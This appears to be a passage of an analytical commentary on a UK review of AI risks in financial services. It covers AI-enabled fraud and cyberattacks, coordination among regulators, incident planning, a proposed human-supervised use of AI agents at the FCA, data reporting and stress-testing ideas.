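Mills expects AI mainly to make familiar frauds faster and cheaper rather than to create new ones. He cites the government's 2025 assessment of money-laundering risks, research by the AI Security Institute, and respondents who reported more convincing impersonation and fake identities. This evidence is mostly qualitative, and he does not estimate how much British fraud already involves AI.

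Cheaper fraud could also change who the victims are. If a convincing attempt costs £5 and one in 1,000 succeeds, a criminal needs to steal more than £5,000 from each victim to make a profit. If the attempt costs 5p, anything over £50 is profitable, so people with very little money become worth targeting.

No single company sees every stage of a fraud. A social media platform may carry the false advert and a phone company the call, while one bank sends the payment and another receives it. Respondents told Mills that companies shared intelligence slowly and inconsistently, struggled to recognise new kinds of fraud, and often acted too late. Mills wants firms and authorities to agree on a minimum set of warning signs and record them in the same way. Some firms were also unsure how the FCA would judge automated fraud controls, which might block genuine customers as well as criminals.

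Mills's assessment of cyberattacks relied heavily on the AI Security Institute's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access. The Institute found that the model could exploit systems with weak security, and expected other models to follow. It could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. Mills concluded that firms that had neglected basic security would become more exposed, and thought it reasonable to assume that such capabilities would be widely available by 2030.

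The Bank of England has become more worried over the past year. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2025), published in December, covered operational resilience in the final chapter, alongside cryptoassets and climate risk. In May 2026 Liz Oakes, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, called Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a "step change in cyber capability" that could help defenders as well as attackers. The July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) listed advances in AI among the main developments affecting stability. MLex's *Don't ignore frontier AI's financial stability risks, UK central bank warns* (2026) reports that the Bank also told firms to act on a joint statement the authorities had issued in May.

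The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described cyber and operational risks as "a more prominent threat to financial stability". It pointed to more sophisticated agents and to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, so restricting access to a model works only until an open model matches the restricted one. Mills's assumption about 2030 may therefore be too relaxed.

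In the October survey, 57% of firms rated the current risk of criminals exploiting AI-related cyber threats at scale as high or severe, and 80% gave that rating for the next one to three years.

Mills also cites the consultancy Bain and Company, which argues that AI exposes existing vulnerabilities but does not create new ones. This supports his emphasis on the basics, but the shared risk remains, because more attempted attacks give criminals more chances to find one badly protected firm. If that firm supplies software to 200 others, all 200 are at risk.

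### Recommendation 2: coordination and a joint incident plan

Britain has no dedicated AI regulator, so Mills asks the FCA to consider working more closely with the authorities that share the job. He divides the risks among existing groups:

| Kind of risk | Existing groups | What Mills would add |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on financial services | AI Consortium, Financial Policy Committee | Perhaps a more formal way for the FCA and PRA to look across the sector |
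| Fraud, financial crime and cyber | Partnerships with government agencies and industry | Closer links with the AI Security Institute and faster warnings |
| Consumers, data and competition | DRCF, UK Regulators Network | More joint work on agents and on who controls access to customers |

The Bank and the FCA convene the AI Consortium with industry. Mills wants the Ombudsman, the compensation scheme and other bodies to consider complaints that affect several of them. He also recommends working more closely with the international groups for securities regulation, financial stability and cybersecurity.

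This could easily produce more meetings without faster decisions. Mills recognises this risk and asks the authorities to check whether they could combine some of the groups' agendas.

Mills's plan for handling incidents is more useful. The authorities already have a framework for responding together to major disruption, whatever its cause. He suggests adding a protocol for AI failures that affect many firms. It would set out when to escalate, who does what and how everyone communicates, and the authorities would rehearse it with partners in Britain and abroad.

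An ordinary outage plan may not be enough for the changed lending model, because the model is still running and each lender has to decide whether to switch it off. If all 40 do so at once, self-employed people may be unable to borrow that week, but if none does, the model will keep wrongly refusing applicants. The FCA would care most about the applicants and the PRA about the lenders' finances, and the lenders would need the two regulators to agree on one answer.

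The AI company would probably know the most about the fault. But the regulators could not use the Critical Third Parties regime to make it join a rehearsal or report the failure to them unless the Treasury had designated it. Mills suggests closer dialogue with AI companies, which may work well if the company is cooperative. Contracts requiring the largest banks' suppliers to take part would be more dependable.

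### Recommendation 6: AI agents at the FCA

Under Mills's agentic supervisory model, the FCA would use AI to watch individual firms and find patterns across them. At first, agents would search, summarise and draft for supervisors. Later they would monitor risk indicators, connect evidence from different firms and suggest further questions. At the approver level, they would prepare requests for information, findings or supervisory actions for a human to approve.

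In the case of the 40 lenders, an agent might detect that total refusals had jumped and find that all 40 used the same supplier. It could then draft a letter asking each lender when its model last changed. A supervisor would read the letter, correct it if necessary and send it. If all the lenders named the same week, the FCA would have a likely cause within days. At present the FCA might depend on complaints, and firms generally report their complaint figures to it only every six months.

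Mills also wants agents to look for market abuse, misleading promotions and complaints that seem minor at each firm but form a pattern across the market. The agents could also speed up applications for authorisation, which would help the FCA with its growth objective.

He would not let the FCA's agents reach the observer level, where AI acts and people only monitor it. Human supervisors would remain responsible for judgements and for decisions to intervene, and the FCA would have to meet the standards of explanation and oversight that it expects of firms. The law is another reason for caution, because a firm can challenge an FCA fine before the Upper Tribunal, and the regulator would need a better justification than an agent's recommendation.

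Stopping there will make the FCA slower than a fully automated system, which could matter in a fast-moving fraud. Mills would allow AI to sort lower-risk alerts, but a person would still decide whether to freeze a firm's business. That seems right, because a mistaken freeze could ruin a sound firm before anyone corrected it. But the person approving a decision has to check the work properly, and a supervisor with 100 drafted letters to clear by five o'clock may miss errors just as the radiologists did.

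### The data firms would have to supply

Agents could not do this work with the reports the FCA receives now. Firms would need to send timely, structured data on outcomes such as refusals, prices and complaints, with more reports triggered by events and fewer periodic returns. The FCA would also need to know which version of a model each firm was using in order to trace a faulty one.

Agreeing on definitions would take as much work as the technology. If one lender counts abandoned applications as refusals and another does not, their combined figures would be misleading. Mills recommends a detailed study of this problem before the FCA commits to widespread communication between its agents and firms' agents. He expects large firms to be ready first, and suggests simpler systems and longer transition periods for small ones.

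Regular data could replace some of the FCA's one-off requests, so not all of the burden would be new. But many firms may not have the results to send. In the October survey, 94% of firms that answered the full questionnaire had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems.

### What the FCA already does

The FCA already has some tools it could build on. It analyses reports of trades for signs of market abuse, and runs a Cyber Coordination Group in which firms share lessons about threats and basic defences. AI Live Testing lets it watch some systems in use. The FCA and the Bank survey firms about AI every two years. The Bank and PRA have separately made AI a supervisory priority for 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026).

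Ordinary supervision still finds many problems, as the reported AI failings at more than 200 firms suggest. But a survey every two years is too infrequent to catch recent changes to a model, and Live Testing is voluntary and covers only a few firms at a time. The FCA's main gap is a lack of frequent, comparable data about the same kind of decision at many firms.

### Objections to the agentic supervisory model

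Before the model could detect any problems, the FCA would have to pay for the new systems and staff training, as well as audit records and secure identities for its agents. Mills gives no budget. Firms would pay to prepare their own data and would also help cover the FCA's costs through the fees that fund it.

False alarms could overwhelm supervisors. If agents checked 50 indicators at 1,000 firms every day, they would make 50,000 checks, and a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 would produce 50 false alarms a day. Supervisors would have to investigate every alert to be sure of finding a real problem among them. The FCA could reduce false alarms by waiting until a pattern lasted a week or appeared at several firms, but it would then respond more slowly to real problems.

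Constant monitoring could also make firms too cautious. A lender that expected questions about every unusual figure might stop lending to newly self-employed people, whose results vary most. Mills wants the FCA to set its thresholds so that monitoring does not discourage reasonable risks. Publishing some of the thresholds would reassure honest lenders, but it would also show others how to stay just below them.

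The hardest objection is that the FCA might rely on the same models as the firms it supervises. An outage could then disable the banks' systems and the FCA's at once. A shared flaw would be worse. If the model misjudged self-employed people's income, the FCA's agent might pass a lender's mistaken refusals as reasonable.

The FCA can avoid much of this by using ordinary statistics to count refusals and complaints, and language models only to read documents and draft letters. It should also keep a second supplier. A sensible first version would have the 20 largest lenders report their refusals each month by type of applicant, along with the version of any model involved. That would cost far less than the full plan and show whether pooling the data reveals anything supervisors had missed.

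### What a stress test or a real incident would reveal

The Bank of England is considering AI scenarios for CBEST and STAR-FS, according to UK Finance. In these programmes, specialists test financial firms' defences against realistic cyberattacks. Tests with AI scenarios could show whether a bank can keep out or contain an AI-assisted attacker. The Treasury Committee has asked for AI stress tests, which could be broader than these.

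In an exercise, the authorities could tell the 20 largest banks and insurers that the AI model each relied on most would be unavailable for five days from Monday morning. Each firm would report which services would stop, which work its staff could do by hand and where it would find a replacement. If 15 firms named the same company as a replacement, the authorities could ask it whether it could serve them all. If most services would continue, there would be less reason to designate an AI developer.

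To test for herding, the authorities could ask ten lenders to assess the same 1,000 invented applications, all of which independent experts considered sound. If two lenders each refused 100 and their mistakes were unrelated, both would refuse about ten of the same applications. An overlap of 80 would be a warning, although lenders might also make the same mistakes because some applications are harder to assess. The authorities should therefore compare the overlap between lenders that share a model with the overlap between lenders that do not.

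For savings, the PRA could ask banks and building societies what would happen if customers withdrew 20% of low-interest balances in a week, and what would happen if they withdrew the same amount over two years. If small societies survived the slower withdrawal but not the faster one, limiting how fast agents can move money would help them more than limiting how many customers can use agents.

A real incident would test things that are hard to rehearse, such as whether firms could reach the AI company at night and whether they had built the replacement systems described in their plans. It would also show how long the FCA took to list the affected firms. The case for recommendation 6 would be strong if that took three days. But if the FCA could produce the list in an hour from the supplier reports that begin in 2027, it might do better to spend the money on more supervisors.
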